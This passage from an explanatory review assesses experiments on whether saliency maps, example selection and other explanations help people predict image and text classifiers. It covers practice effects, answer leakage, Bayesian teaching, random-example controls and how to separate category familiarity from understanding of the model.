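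These 20 comparisons overlap because each prediction counts once under its type of data and once under its type of test. If no explanation had any effect, 20 comparisons would produce one *p*-value below .05 on average, and Hase and Bansal found two. A standard correction for 20 comparisons would require a *p*-value below .0025. Correcting for only ten, to allow for the overlap, would require one below .005, and neither result is close to that.

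The intervals are also wide, at about ten points either way. Anchor's effect on census incomes, for example, could be anywhere from a loss of nearly 4 points to a gain of nearly 14. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think LIME works and Anchor doesn't. Hase and Bansal advise caution about the results for this reason.

The methods are also hard to compare with one another because the prototype method is itself a classifier, so students in that group were predicting a different neural network from the one that LIME explained. If one network was easier to learn about, its explanations would look better than they were.

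### Practice effects

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students answered the same items a second time after studying the same examples again with explanations. Hase and Bansal write that any improvement was "attributable only to the addition of explanations", but practice or more time to think could also have improved the students' answers. No group repeated the test without explanations, so the size of that effect is unknown.

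*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* criticises the fixed order for this reason, and its data show how much people can improve without explanations. Between the first and last sessions, the groups that never saw explanations improved from 55.7% to 62.9% on wolves and from 70.1% to 78.6% on leaves, but on foxes they ended where they started. However, they had new examples in each session, so they had more to learn from than students who went back to the same 16 examples.

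In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, accuracy fell after three of the five kinds of explanation, and the average change was only 0.2 points, so practice can't have helped much unless the explanations hurt accuracy. In the counterfactual tests, accuracy rose after all five, by an average of 6 points. Five quite different kinds of explanation may all have helped, but a practice effect of 6 points would produce much the same pattern. It would also account for 6 of the 9.5 points that the prototype method gained.

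Hase and Bansal did check whether bad luck on the first attempt could explain the gains, since people who do badly by chance tend to do better on the second. This is unlikely for the largest gains, which came from groups whose first scores were above average or just below it.

An experimenter can measure the effect of practice by asking another group to repeat the test without explanations, then subtracting that group's gain from the gain of the group that saw explanations. Reversing the order for half of the participants would not work, because people cannot unlearn an explanation before taking the test without it. The experimenter can also assign each person to only one condition, as *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* did. Everyone then gets the same amount of practice, but the study needs more people.

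### How explanations leak the answer

When people see an explanation alongside a test item, they may be able to read the answer from it. This is called leakage, and it happens in four steps:

1. The classifier gives an output for the test item.
2. A program builds an explanation of that output.
3. The participant sees the item and the explanation, and has to predict the output.
4. If different outputs lead to recognisably different explanations, the participant can work backwards from the explanation to the output.

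*Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a bird detector whose saliency map marks the upper half of the image when it detects a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. A person who notices this will predict every output correctly when they can see the map, but will do no better than before when they can't.

Most cases are less clear. On the barn photograph, Yang and colleagues' map marks the weathervane because the program computed the map for the answer "flagpole". A participant might reason that a tall, thin object suggests a flagpole and get the answer right. They would have got the answer partly from the map, but they would also have learned what the classifier responded to in this photograph. A later test without maps would show whether they could use that lesson on other photographs.

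Examples can also leak the answer, even if they are ordinary training images with correct labels. Yang and colleagues chose helpful examples separately for each test photograph, so the choice depended on the answer that participants had to predict.

Suppose the classifier labels the barn photograph "flagpole". The program might pick two flagpoles next to buildings, and two barns that look nothing like the one in the photograph. If the classifier had labeled it "barn", the program might have picked similar barns and dissimilar flagpoles. A participant who chooses whichever category looks more like the test photograph will often be right in either case, without knowing how ResNet-50 works.

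An experimenter cannot detect this leak by using a control group that sees random examples. Random examples contain no hint of the answer, so the leak would widen the gap between the two groups and make the helpful examples seem more instructive than they are. To rule out the leak, the experimenter can choose examples without using the classifier's output for the test item, or remove the examples and test people on new photographs.

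Yang and colleagues' results suggest that participants made little use of the leak. Matching the examples to the photograph should have helped whether the classifier was right or wrong, but participants did clearly better with helpful examples than with random ones only when it was right. In those cases, examples that point to the classifier's answer also point to the true category, so they may just have helped people recognise what was in the photograph.

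Im and colleagues tested whether people can use a leak. Their participants, who had experience of machine learning, saw a photograph and a copy with one region blurred. They predicted whether the blurring would change the output of a classifier that detects trains and buses. One of the saliency maps was an "oracle", which followed simple rules designed to give away the answer. People who saw it throughout the experiment scored 68.1%, compared with 56.9% for people without explanations, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .17). Their descriptions showed that they had interpreted the maps in widely different ways.

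Including such a map also helps researchers interpret a negative result. If people don't benefit even from a map that contains the answer, the experiment may be unable to detect the benefit of an ordinary map. This study probably has that problem, because the published percentages are consistent with only six people in each group.

### Does the benefit last once the explanation is gone?

An explanation can help someone predict the classifier's output on the current item without teaching them anything they can use on the next one. Both kinds of help may be valuable. An analyst who always has a saliency map on screen needs help only with the current item, but a pilot who must anticipate what an automated system will do in a new situation needs to have learned something beforehand. To measure the two separately, an experimenter has to vary when people see the explanation.

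Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed explanations only during training, only during the test, or during both. None of these groups did significantly better than the matching group without explanations. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations that weren't there. The group that saw explanations only in training can be compared with people who had the same training without them, which is close to the design that Hase and Bansal later described as new.

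*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports a more positive result for a similar system. People saw a photograph, a question and some explanations, and predicted whether the system would answer correctly. Explanations improved their predictions on questions that the system got wrong. But people could see the explanations while making their predictions, and an improvement only on those questions may just mean that they had become more suspicious of the system.

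In Im and colleagues' study, people used saliency maps differently depending on when they saw them. Of those who saw maps only in training, 39% mentioned comparing a test image with similar training examples, compared with 6% of those who had maps throughout. The second group mostly described reading each map on its own, which may have made them less likely to notice general patterns. Maps also seem to have distracted people in other ways. Of the people without explanations, 83% mentioned that the classifier's negative answers tended not to change when the researchers blurred the image, compared with 12.5% of those with ordinary saliency maps.

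*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people a much better chance to learn. Its 173 participants worked with classifiers that detect fake hotel reviews. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, compared with nearly 90% for the classifiers, so they have few firm beliefs to project onto the classifiers. Participants first guessed the classifier's output for a review, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the classifier less confident in that output, without changing what the review said about the stay. The output and confidence updated as they typed.

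Some participants also saw highlights on the words that mattered most, but only during training. The control group could edit the reviews and query the classifier in the same way, but without highlights. After every two training reviews, everyone did a test review with no highlights, so they did not have to remember what they had learned for long. On average, people made 7.5 edits to each review, so they saw the classifier's outputs for about 225 different texts.

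The explanations still didn't help people predict outputs. For BERT, a neural network that processes text, the control group predicted 57.1% correctly. The four groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%, and none of the differences was significant. The other classifier just added up a weight for each word, but showing people these weights made little difference either (54.5%, compared with 53.1% without them). These figures combine guesses from training and test. People made some of the training guesses when they had seen at most a few explanations, so the figures may understate what they knew by the end.

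Editing gave a different result. The table below gives the share of reviews for which participants managed to flip the classifier's output.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Flipped in training | Flipped in test, without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | None | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Word weights | The weights | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients, a type of highlight | 23.6% | 13.6% |
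| BERT | Highlights and word lists from a simpler imitator | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Seeing the weights made people far better at fooling the simple classifier, but almost all of this advantage disappeared in the test, when they could no longer see them. The same happened with integrated gradients. Testing people only with the highlights on screen would have made both explanations appear to work well.

The last method did produce lasting learning. Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier to imitate BERT, then showed participants the simple classifier's highlights and the 20 words it associated most strongly with each category. These participants flipped far more of BERT's outputs than the control group did, even after the highlights and lists were removed. But they were no better at predicting BERT, scoring 55.7%. Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few associations without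 knowing how the classifier combines them. Someone who knows that a word pushes BERT towards "fake" can make a useful edit, but predicting BERT's output for a whole review may mean weighing dozens of words that push in both directions.

### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments on people have not always kept these controls. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. Volunteers first saw its answer to the original question, then its written explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

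Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. But they describe no group that answered twice without explanations, and practice could easily account for a gain of 2 points. The effect also varied with how they altered the question, from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6. The volunteers' comments suggest this was because explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question, but did little when the altered question introduced a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

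*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used a forward test with 20 beer reviews and 20 news items. Participants first classified the texts themselves without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the model's outputs. The two stages therefore differed in the task as well as in whether participants saw explanations. The explanations also showed how much each concept had contributed to the choice between categories, so participants may have been able to read the answer from them. Belief projection, in which participants assume the model shares their own answer, would also often have worked because the models were right on 80% to 90% of the texts.

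Poché and colleagues observe that controlled studies with people are hard to scale, which may be one reason recent ones are so limited. But in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, each participant needed only five to eight minutes, and testing one more explanation method in one scenario cost about $50. Adding a control group that repeats a short online test without explanations should cost about the same.

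## Do well-chosen examples beat random or misleading ones?

Researchers have proposed many methods for selecting examples, but several of the best-known human tests did not compare selected examples with random ones. Yang and colleagues did so in the barn experiment, using a method called Bayesian teaching and an unusual definition of "random".

### How Bayesian teaching picks examples

Bayesian teaching draws on psychological research into how people teach and learn from examples, including a 2014 paper by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths. It uses two programs, a learner model and a teacher. The learner model estimates what a person would conclude from a set of examples. The teacher, which is given the classifier's answer for a photograph, picks the examples. It favours the sets most likely to lead the learner to that answer, even when the answer is wrong. For the barn photograph, it looks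 for examples that would make a learner answer "flagpole".

In the barn experiment, each set had two images from the category that the classifier chose and two from the alternative. The learner model measures how well the photograph fits each pair, then calculates the probability of reaching the classifier's answer:

predicted helpfulness = fit to the classifier's category ÷ (fit to the classifier's category + fit to the other category)

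Here are three sets of examples for the barn photograph, with invented fits:

| Fit to the two flagpoles | Fit to the two barns | Predicted helpfulness | Effect on the simulated learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 ÷ 0.35 = 0.86 | Helpful: it will probably answer "flagpole" |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.50 | None: it could answer either way |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 ÷ 0.35 = 0.14 | Misleading: it will probably answer "barn" |

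The formula's result depends only on the ratio of the two fits. Fits of 0.03 and 0.005 would also give 0.86, even though the photograph would then look little like any of the four examples. A person might find such a set confusing, but it would score as high as the set in the top row.

The program calculates each fit in three steps:

1. ResNet-50 turns every image into a list of numbers, called features. A further transformation rescales them so that images of the same category vary by a standard amount.
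2. For each feature, the learner model estimates the centre of the category from its two examples, *u*₁ and *u*₂. The estimate is Ψ ÷ (2Ψ + 1) × (*u*₁ + *u*₂), where Ψ measures how widely the centres of different categories are spread on that feature.
3. The fit is the height, at the photograph's position, of a bell curve around the estimated centre.

If Ψ is large, the multiplier is close to one half, so the estimated centre is close to the average of the two examples. If Ψ is small, the feature hardly distinguishes the categories, so the examples have little effect and the estimated centre stays near the average for all categories.

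Each photograph has around 100 billion possible sets of four examples, too many to check. Yang and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random pairs from each category and combined them into a million sets. For the helpful condition, they required a predicted helpfulness above 0.8, whereas pure Bayesian teaching would pick a set with a probability proportional to its predicted helpfulness.

They made the saliency maps on the same principle, treating pixels as small examples. The program covered an image with each of 1,000 random masks and recorded the probability ResNet-50 assigned to the category in question. It then averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left this probability high. The resulting map showed pixels as important if they stayed visible in the heavily weighted masks.

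### What the examples did in the barn experiment

Yang and colleagues compared people who saw examples with people who saw none, then compared helpful examples with "random" ones. They also tested whether predictions were more accurate on trials where the formula gave the examples a higher score. The table below shows the change in the log odds of a correct prediction.

| Comparison | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
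|---|---|---|
| Any examples against none | −0.13 (*p* = .11) | +0.02 (*p* = .49) |
| Helpful examples against "random" ones | +0.77 (*p* < .0001) | +0.06 (*p* = .08) |
| Higher predicted helpfulness | +0.77 (*p* < .0001) | −0.01 (*p* = .89) |

(The two values of 0.77 come from different analyses and are equal by coincidence.)

Simply showing people examples made no significant difference. When the classifier was right, people predicted it much better with helpful examples than with "random" ones. The log-odds of a correct prediction rose by 0.77, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2, so a person who would predict 75% of the classifier's successes with "random" examples would predict about 87% with helpful ones. When the classifier was wrong, the difference was tiny and not significant, equivalent to going from predicting 40% of its errors to about 41%.

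Predicted helpfulness followed the same pattern. When the classifier was right, people predicted its output more accurately if the formula gave the examples a higher helpfulness score, but when it was wrong, the score was unrelated to their accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that examples must be carefully selected, not just shown. Their data support this for cases the classifier gets right. But the size of the benefit depends on what the "random" group saw.

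### "Random" examples that were not ordinary random draws

Yang and colleagues chose the random sets so that the 150 trials were spread evenly across five equal bands of predicted helpfulness, from 0 to 0.2 up to 0.8 to 1. They did not simply draw two flagpoles and two barns blindly from the training data. About 30 sets were as helpful as those in the helpful condition, and about 30 were strongly misleading. Roughly half of all the sets would have pushed the simulated learner away from the classifier's answer.

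This is a sensible way to test the formula, because it provides examples at every level of predicted helpfulness, but it doesn't measure well how much people gain from a selection method. Someone without a method would draw examples blindly, and blind draws are probably less misleading than the "random" sets. The classifier labeled the barn photograph a flagpole because, in its features, the photograph is closer to typical flagpoles than to typical barns, so four ordinary images would often lead the learner model to the same answer. The published results don't include the average helpfulness of blind draws, but it is probably higher than the roughly 0.5 for the "random" sets.

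A rough calculation suggests that the "random" examples did considerable harm. On cases the classifier got right, people with examples did slightly worse on average than people without them, by 0.13 in log odds. The helpful and "random" groups were almost the same size (209 and 210 people), and the helpful group did better by 0.77. If the two analyses are comparable, helpful examples raised the log odds by about 0.25 compared with no examples, and "random" ones lowered them by about 0.5. Harm from the "random" examples would then account for about two-thirds of the gap between the groups. These proportions could be well off, because the two analyses used different subsets of the data and the −0.13 estimate is itself uncertain.

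A separate experiment on preferences, in which Yang and colleagues did draw the random examples blindly, had a similar result. People chose the helpful pair over the random pair only 53% of the time, compared with 64% over a misleading pair. These participants apparently found random examples almost as good as selected ones.

The groups shown helpful and "random" examples also did not see identical trials, which weakens the comparison between them. Their 300 trials contained 167 different pairings of categories, whereas two matching sets of 150 trials would have contained at most 150 pairings. Some of the "random" group's choices may therefore have been harder or easier for reasons unrelated to the examples. The analysis adjusted for how familiar each pairing was and how accurate the classifier was on the category, which should remove part of this problem.

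Testing ordinary random draws would require only one more group of participants. Selecting examples might well help, but probably by less than one would infer from the 0.77.

### Why the examples did not help with errors

Yang and colleagues suggest that incorrect judgements are harder to teach. The formula offers two more specific reasons.

The learner model uses the same neural network and features as the classifier, so if those features group the barn photograph with flagpoles, they do so for both programs. A few flagpole examples may then be enough to make the learner model predict "flagpole", while a person looking at the same images still sees a barn. Yang and colleagues found signs of this mismatch in the label-only group. When the classifier was right about an image, people did better on the categories that it generally classified well, as expected if the classifier resembles a human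 learner. When it was wrong about the image, the participants' performance no longer matched the classifier's in this way.

The formula also assumes that the learner starts with even odds between the two categories, but people who project their own beliefs start with a strong opinion. Suppose a participant is 95% sure that the classifier will answer "barn", so the odds of "flagpole" are 1 to 19. The helpful set in the table above has fits in a ratio of 6 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio, giving odds of 6 to 19. This raises the participant's probability for "flagpole" from 5% to 24%, so they will still answer "barn". To change their prediction, the teacher would need a set with a ratio above 19 to 1, which corresponds to a predicted helpfulness above 0.95.

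A better learner model could include each person's starting belief that the classifier will agree with them. The teacher would then need to estimate how strong that belief is and look for much more persuasive examples for images the classifier gets wrong. For some errors, there may be no four training images that are persuasive enough.

### Nearest neighbours in the baseball experiment

The simplest way to choose examples is to show the cases most similar to the test item. Glasgow and colleagues did this with the baseball classifier, and their results show the method's strength and weakness.

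The classifier used a neural network trained on ImageNet, with its last ten layers removed, to turn each photograph into 4,096 features. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then used these features to classify the photograph as about baseball or not. To find neighbours, Glasgow and colleagues used t-SNE to compress the features of 9,023 photographs into a two-dimensional map, and took the four images closest to the test photograph. A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between points described by 4,096 numbers, so these were not always the four most similar images in the original features.

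The two groups scored about the same in the first block, before anyone had seen neighbours. In the second block, the group shown neighbours averaged 13.9 correct predictions out of 20, and the control group averaged 13.4. In the final block, the averages were 14.3 and 12.8. This final gap is highly significant (*p* < .0001), but nearly half of it appeared because the control group's score fell.

The neighbours helped people beat the control group, but people with neighbours only just beat the simple rule of always predicting that the classifier would be right. That rule would have scored 14 photographs, compared with a final average of 14.3 with neighbours.

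People did better when more of the neighbours belonged to the category that the classifier was about to choose, so some sets of neighbours were helpful and others misleading, in the sense used for the barn experiment. Glasgow and colleagues had deliberately picked many photographs whose neighbours came from the opposite category. Four baseball photographs beneath a picture of a football match help people if the classifier is about to label the match "baseball", but mislead them if it is about to label it correctly. Mixed or contrary neighbours would presumably be less common in everyday use, and the effect of showing neighbours could then be quite different.

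Glasgow and colleagues don't report what a person would score by always predicting the majority category among the neighbours. A score above 14.3 would mean that people failed to use all the information in front of them. A lower score would mean that they combined the neighbours with something else, perhaps what they had learned from the feedback after each trial.

People's own labels for the photographs also became less accurate as soon as the neighbours appeared. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4%, or about one more mislabelled photograph per person in each block. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people had begun to see the images somewhat as the classifier does, and call this "mechanomorphizing".

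This makes the gain in prediction harder to interpret. A person might look at four baseball photographs, decide that an ambiguous picture must be about baseball, and assume that the classifier will agree. If the classifier makes the same mistake, the prediction is correct, but only because the photographs changed the person's own belief and the person projected it onto the classifier. Only people who know that the picture is not about baseball, and predict "baseball" anyway, have anticipated an error. Glasgow and colleagues collected both people's own answers and their predictions of the classifier's answers on every trial, so their data could separate the two groups.

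Seeing the neighbours made people slightly less confident, even though they predicted better than the control group. Their confidence averaged 4.75 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.89 in the control group. At any given level of confidence, they were right more often than the control group.

None of this shows that near neighbours are better than random images, because the control group saw no extra images. The 2025 experiment on feature-guided neighbours doesn't settle the question either, since it compared two ways of choosing similar cases.

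### Typical examples, odd examples and comparisons

Neighbour-based methods and Bayesian teaching choose examples for a single test item, while other methods choose a set that represents the whole collection. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that typical examples, or prototypes, give people an oversimplified picture. They add criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes fail to represent. For a breed of dog, the prototypes might be adult dogs standing side-on, and the criticisms might include a puppy or a dog in a costume.

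The method uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the difference between two collections. It adds prototypes one at a time, each time choosing the image that brings the set of prototypes closest to the full collection. It then picks criticisms from the regions of the collection that the prototypes represent worst.

Kim and colleagues tested the method in a small pilot study in which people classified images with the help of different kinds of examples. One of the four conditions used random images, according to Jitkrittum's (2017) summary of the paper. People did better with prototypes and criticisms together than in any other condition, including random images, although they took longer.

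But the comparison doesn't show that the criticisms were well chosen. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, pointed out that people might have done as well with prototypes and randomly chosen criticisms. Random images from a large collection will include some odd ones, and the benefit may have come from variety. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same prototypes with random images instead of the criticisms.

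Participants in the pilot had to say which category an image belonged to, not predict a classifier's output, so they could do well by learning the categories. To test whether people understand a classifier, an experimenter could sort the images by the classifier's outputs, including its errors, and ask people to predict the output for new ones. Criticisms might be especially useful in such a test, since a classifier is presumably more likely to misclassify unusual images.

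*The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, by Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), tested examples in QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what the player is drawing, and collected responses from 1,150 users. Normative examples were other people's drawings of what the player had been asked to draw. Comparative examples were similar-looking drawings from other categories. A player whose drawing of an avocado went unrecognised might see typical avocados in the normative condition, and pears and potatoes that resembled the player's drawing in the comparative condition.

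When the network failed to recognise a drawing, people who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it was more capable. Comparative examples did not always improve people's opinions of the system, possibly because they exposed the network's limitations and surprised people. But people need to know about those limitations to predict the network's mistakes, and pictures of the drawings it confuses could be the right examples for that. Cai and colleagues measured perceptions, so we can't tell from their results whether comparative examples would have led to better predictions.

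### Examples fitted to the learner

The same examples may be useful to one person and redundant for another. Rong, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *I-CEE*, criticise Bayesian teaching for treating all learners alike and propose a method that adapts to what each person already knows:

1. The program breaks down the classifier's internal features into a small number of concepts, which might correspond to colour or shape.
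2. The user labels some images, and the program estimates how well they use each concept, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. The program selects training images on which it expects the user to disagree with the classifier and where seeing the explanation should teach them most.

The last step relies on the hypercorrection effect, a finding from educational psychology that people are more likely to correct a mistake after feedback if they were confident when they made it.

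Rong and colleagues recruited 100 people and assigned half to I-CEE and half to Bayesian teaching. Each person studied 20 training images with saliency maps and the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for 15 new images. They did this for traffic signs and for four similar species of seabird. I-CEE improved prediction accuracy by 11.5% over Bayesian teaching on traffic signs (*p* = .007), but the two groups scored similarly on birds.

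On the six bird images that the classifier got wrong, the I-CEE group correctly predicted 46.3% of the classifier's outputs and the Bayesian teaching group 40.3%. Rong and colleagues present this as evidence that their method helps with the harder cases, but the difference is about a third of an image per person, and they report no significance test for it. If the overall scores were equal, the I-CEE group must have done about four points worse on the other nine images, so its members may simply have expected the classifier to make more errors.

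The traffic sign result is stronger, but no group in the study saw random examples. Rong and colleagues attribute I-CEE's success to its examples covering all four kinds of sign, while Bayesian teaching's examples brought out the important features of only two. Twenty signs drawn at random from four equally common kinds would include all four about 99% of the time, so random examples might have done as well as I-CEE. In that case, the study would have found a weakness in its version of Bayesian teaching and no advantage in personalised examples.

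The study also did not test personalisation directly on people. Rong and colleagues selected the examples for an imaginary user who could tell apart only two of the four categories. They had the real participants first study just two categories, to put them in a similar position. Everyone in the I-CEE group was taught as if they were this user, whatever they knew about birds or road signs. A direct test would give some people examples fitted to their own answers and others examples fitted to somebody else's. Rong and colleagues ran this test only with simulated users, who did much better with examples selected for them than with examples selected for a user with the opposite expertise.

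Yang and colleagues used Bayesian teaching to pick four examples for a particular photograph and left them on the screen while people made their predictions, which allows leakage. Rong and colleagues used it to pick 20 examples to teach people about the classifier in general, then tested those people on new images. Because the two uses differ, the poor result for Bayesian teaching on traffic signs doesn't contradict its better result in the barn experiment.

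In *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant*, Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2023) found that people identified a classifier's rule more successfully from selected examples than from randomly sampled ones. The classifier was a neural network that applied a logical rule to images of letters, which could be rotated or resized. A made-up rule of this kind is "the image contains an A but no B". To select the examples, the researchers assumed that people expect simple rules, and balanced the complexity of the examples against how accurately they expected people to reproduce the classifier's behaviour.

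This was probably a favourable case for selected examples. If a classifier follows a short rule, a few cases can rule out every simple alternative. One image with an A, one with an A and a B, and one with only a B already narrow the possibilities a great deal, while a random sample may contain several images that give the same information. ResNet-50 has no comparably short rule for telling barns from flagpoles, so four images can give only a rough idea of what it does. People may also have strong opinions about what a barn looks like, but are unlikely to have any about an arbitrary rule for letters.

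### Examples of what activates part of a network

Researchers have also used examples to explain individual units, the components of a neural network that respond to particular patterns, which might be stripes or a dog's face. One common explanation is a feature visualisation, a synthetic image made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the unit more active. The result often looks like a surreal mix of textures and parts of objects.

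*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared these synthetic images with ordinary photographs chosen because they made a unit most or least active. Participants saw nine reference images of each kind, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more strongly. They were predicting the activity of one part of the network, not the classifier's final output.

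The ten people in the main experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs on the trials they got right. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images when people saw a single reference image instead of several.

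These effects are much larger than any in the barn or baseball experiments. One likely reason is that participants had no prior beliefs about what an arbitrary unit responds to, so nearly all of their success had to come from the reference images. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could. One of the two test photographs came from the images that activated the unit most and the other from those that activated it least, and participants learned the correct answer after every trial. Borowski and colleagues say their results are closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve in a less favourable setting.

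Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues next used a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a different part hidden by a square in that part's average colour. Participants had to choose the copy that would activate the unit more strongly. To do this reliably, they had to know which part of the photograph the unit was responding to. This task resembles counterfactual simulation, whereas the earlier one was closer to forward simulation.

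The researchers tested five groups of 50 people recruited online. The group without reference images scored 60%, and the group with synthetic images scored about 67%. The other three groups scored 66% to 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Every kind of example helped a little, and none was clearly better than the others.

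Unlike in the earlier experiment, people without references scored well above 50%, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would matter more than covering a patch of sky. The examples also identified the right answer less clearly. Nine photographs of dogs show that a unit responds to dogs, but dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so the photographs can't show which of the two activates the unit. Synthetic images gave people no measurable advantage over photographs in this experiment, although supporters of feature visualisation had expected them to solve this problem by isolating the feature that matters.

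## How can understanding of the classifier be separated from familiarity with the categories?

If a classifier tells Border terriers from Norwich terriers correctly in 90% of photographs, a dog breeder could predict most of its outputs just by naming each dog's breed. A newcomer would often get the breed wrong and so score lower. If the newcomer then learned to tell the breeds apart from labelled photographs, their predictions would improve, but they would still know nothing about the classifier.

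In a two-choice test, the size of this effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier is right on a share *p* of the items, and a person who always predicts their own label names a share *q* of them correctly. Then

prediction accuracy = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

The person's prediction is correct when the person and the classifier both get the breed right or both get it wrong. The table gives the results for three people who know nothing about the classifier.

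| | Own-label accuracy | Prediction accuracy if the classifier is right on 90% | on 50% | on 33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 60% | 58% | 50% | 47% |
| Newcomer after seeing examples | 80% | 74% | 50% | 40% |
| Breeder | 95% | 86% | 50% | 35% |

With the accurate classifier, the examples raise the newcomer's score by 16 points, so an experimenter could easily conclude that the examples had explained the classifier. When the classifier is right on a third of the items, as in the barn experiment, the same learning lowers the score by about 7 points. The formula assumes that the person and the classifier make mistakes independently. If both tend to get blurred photographs wrong, for example, the person will score higher than the score in the table.

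### Familiarity in the barn experiment

Yang and colleagues ran a separate study with seven raters to measure how familiar the categories were. A rater marked a trial as familiar if they thought they could match the category names to its images. The score for each pair of categories was the share of raters who did so, from 0 to 1.

When the classifier was right, the log odds of a correct prediction were 1.10 higher for pairs that all seven raters found familiar than for pairs that none did, which tripled the odds. When it was wrong, the log odds were 0.92 lower for the familiar pairs, which cut the odds by 60%. A participant who predicted 70% of the classifier's successes on the unfamiliar pairs would predict about 88% on the familiar ones. A participant who predicted half of its errors on the unfamiliar pairs would predict about 28% on the familiar ones.

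Belief projection would produce this pattern, because people who recognise a barn easily will expect the classifier to recognise it too. Yang and colleagues connect it to research on social prediction, which has found that people start from their own preferences and beliefs when predicting what others will do. But a participant might give the same answers by assuming that a trained classifier is usually right and then working out the true category as well as they can. Telling some people the robot's real error rate would help separate the two explanations, since it should change the answers of someone who had merely overestimated its accuracy.

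The familiarity score is also a rough measure. Each pair of categories has one score for all participants, so a dog breeder and a newcomer to dogs received the same score for terriers. Familiar pairs, such as barns and flagpoles, may also look less alike, which may explain some of the effect, although the analysis adjusted for the classifier's accuracy on each category. Random disagreement among only seven raters would normally make the measured effect too small, so the real effect may be larger.

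Both saliency maps and examples weakened the link between familiarity and prediction, as the table shows in log odds.

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of familiarity, across all conditions | +1.10 | −0.92 |
| Change in this effect with saliency maps | −0.51 | +0.70 |
| Change in this effect with examples | −1.01 | +0.33 |

(The top row comes from a different regression, so the rows cannot be added together.)

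Yang and colleagues regard the weaker link as their best evidence that explanations reduce belief projection. Their argument is fairly convincing for the maps, because a person has to know what a barn looks like to notice that the classifier is relying on the weathervane and ignoring the building. A map should therefore expose errors best in familiar categories. The link would also weaken if confused participants had started to guess, but guessing can't explain the whole result. In the group that saw both maps and helpful examples, sensitivity fell by 6 points and specificity rose by 11. Enough guessing to cause that fall in sensitivity would have raised specificity by only about 3 points.

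The evidence from the examples is much more ambiguous. When the classifier was right, the examples improved predictions for unfamiliar categories and worsened them for familiar ones, and when it was wrong, they did the reverse. The results for unfamiliar categories are what we would expect if the examples taught people about terriers and nothing about the classifier. Participants would name more dogs correctly, assume that the classifier agreed, and so predict more of its successes and fewer of its errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that the examples gave people a working idea of categories they didn't know. In that case, the link with familiarity weakened because the unfamiliar categories had become more familiar, and people may have been projecting as much as before.

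### What generic labels remove

When the categories have generic labels, people can't use what they remember about the category names and have to work out the categories from the examples. Without examples they could only guess, so Yang and colleagues left out the condition with generic labels and no examples.

Everyone in the groups without examples knew the category names, so comparing examples with no examples measures only how much examples help people who already have names such as "barn" and "flagpole". Most people know what those are without seeing pictures. Examples might help people without names much more, but nobody can measure that difference, because a comparison group with neither names nor examples could only guess.

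Real names had only a small effect. They raised the log odds of a correct prediction by 0.24 where the classifier was right and by 0.07 where it was wrong, which would raise 75% to about 79% and 40% to about 42%. The effect of prior knowledge could be larger, because people can recognize a category without being told its name. Anyone who sees two pictures of barns labeled "Category A" will think "barn" and can then use everything they know about barns. Generic labels therefore work best when people can't name what they see. With silky and Yorkshire terriers, such labels hide useful information from a breeder, but less from someone who has never heard of either breed.

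### Asking for both answers

An experimenter can also ask participants for their own label along with their prediction, as Glasgow and colleagues did. A correct prediction that differs from the participant's own label cannot come from projection, but it could still come from guessing or general suspicion. The experimenter should therefore check how often participants predict a label different from their own when the classifier agrees with them. Participants who understand the classifier will do this mainly when it disagrees with them.

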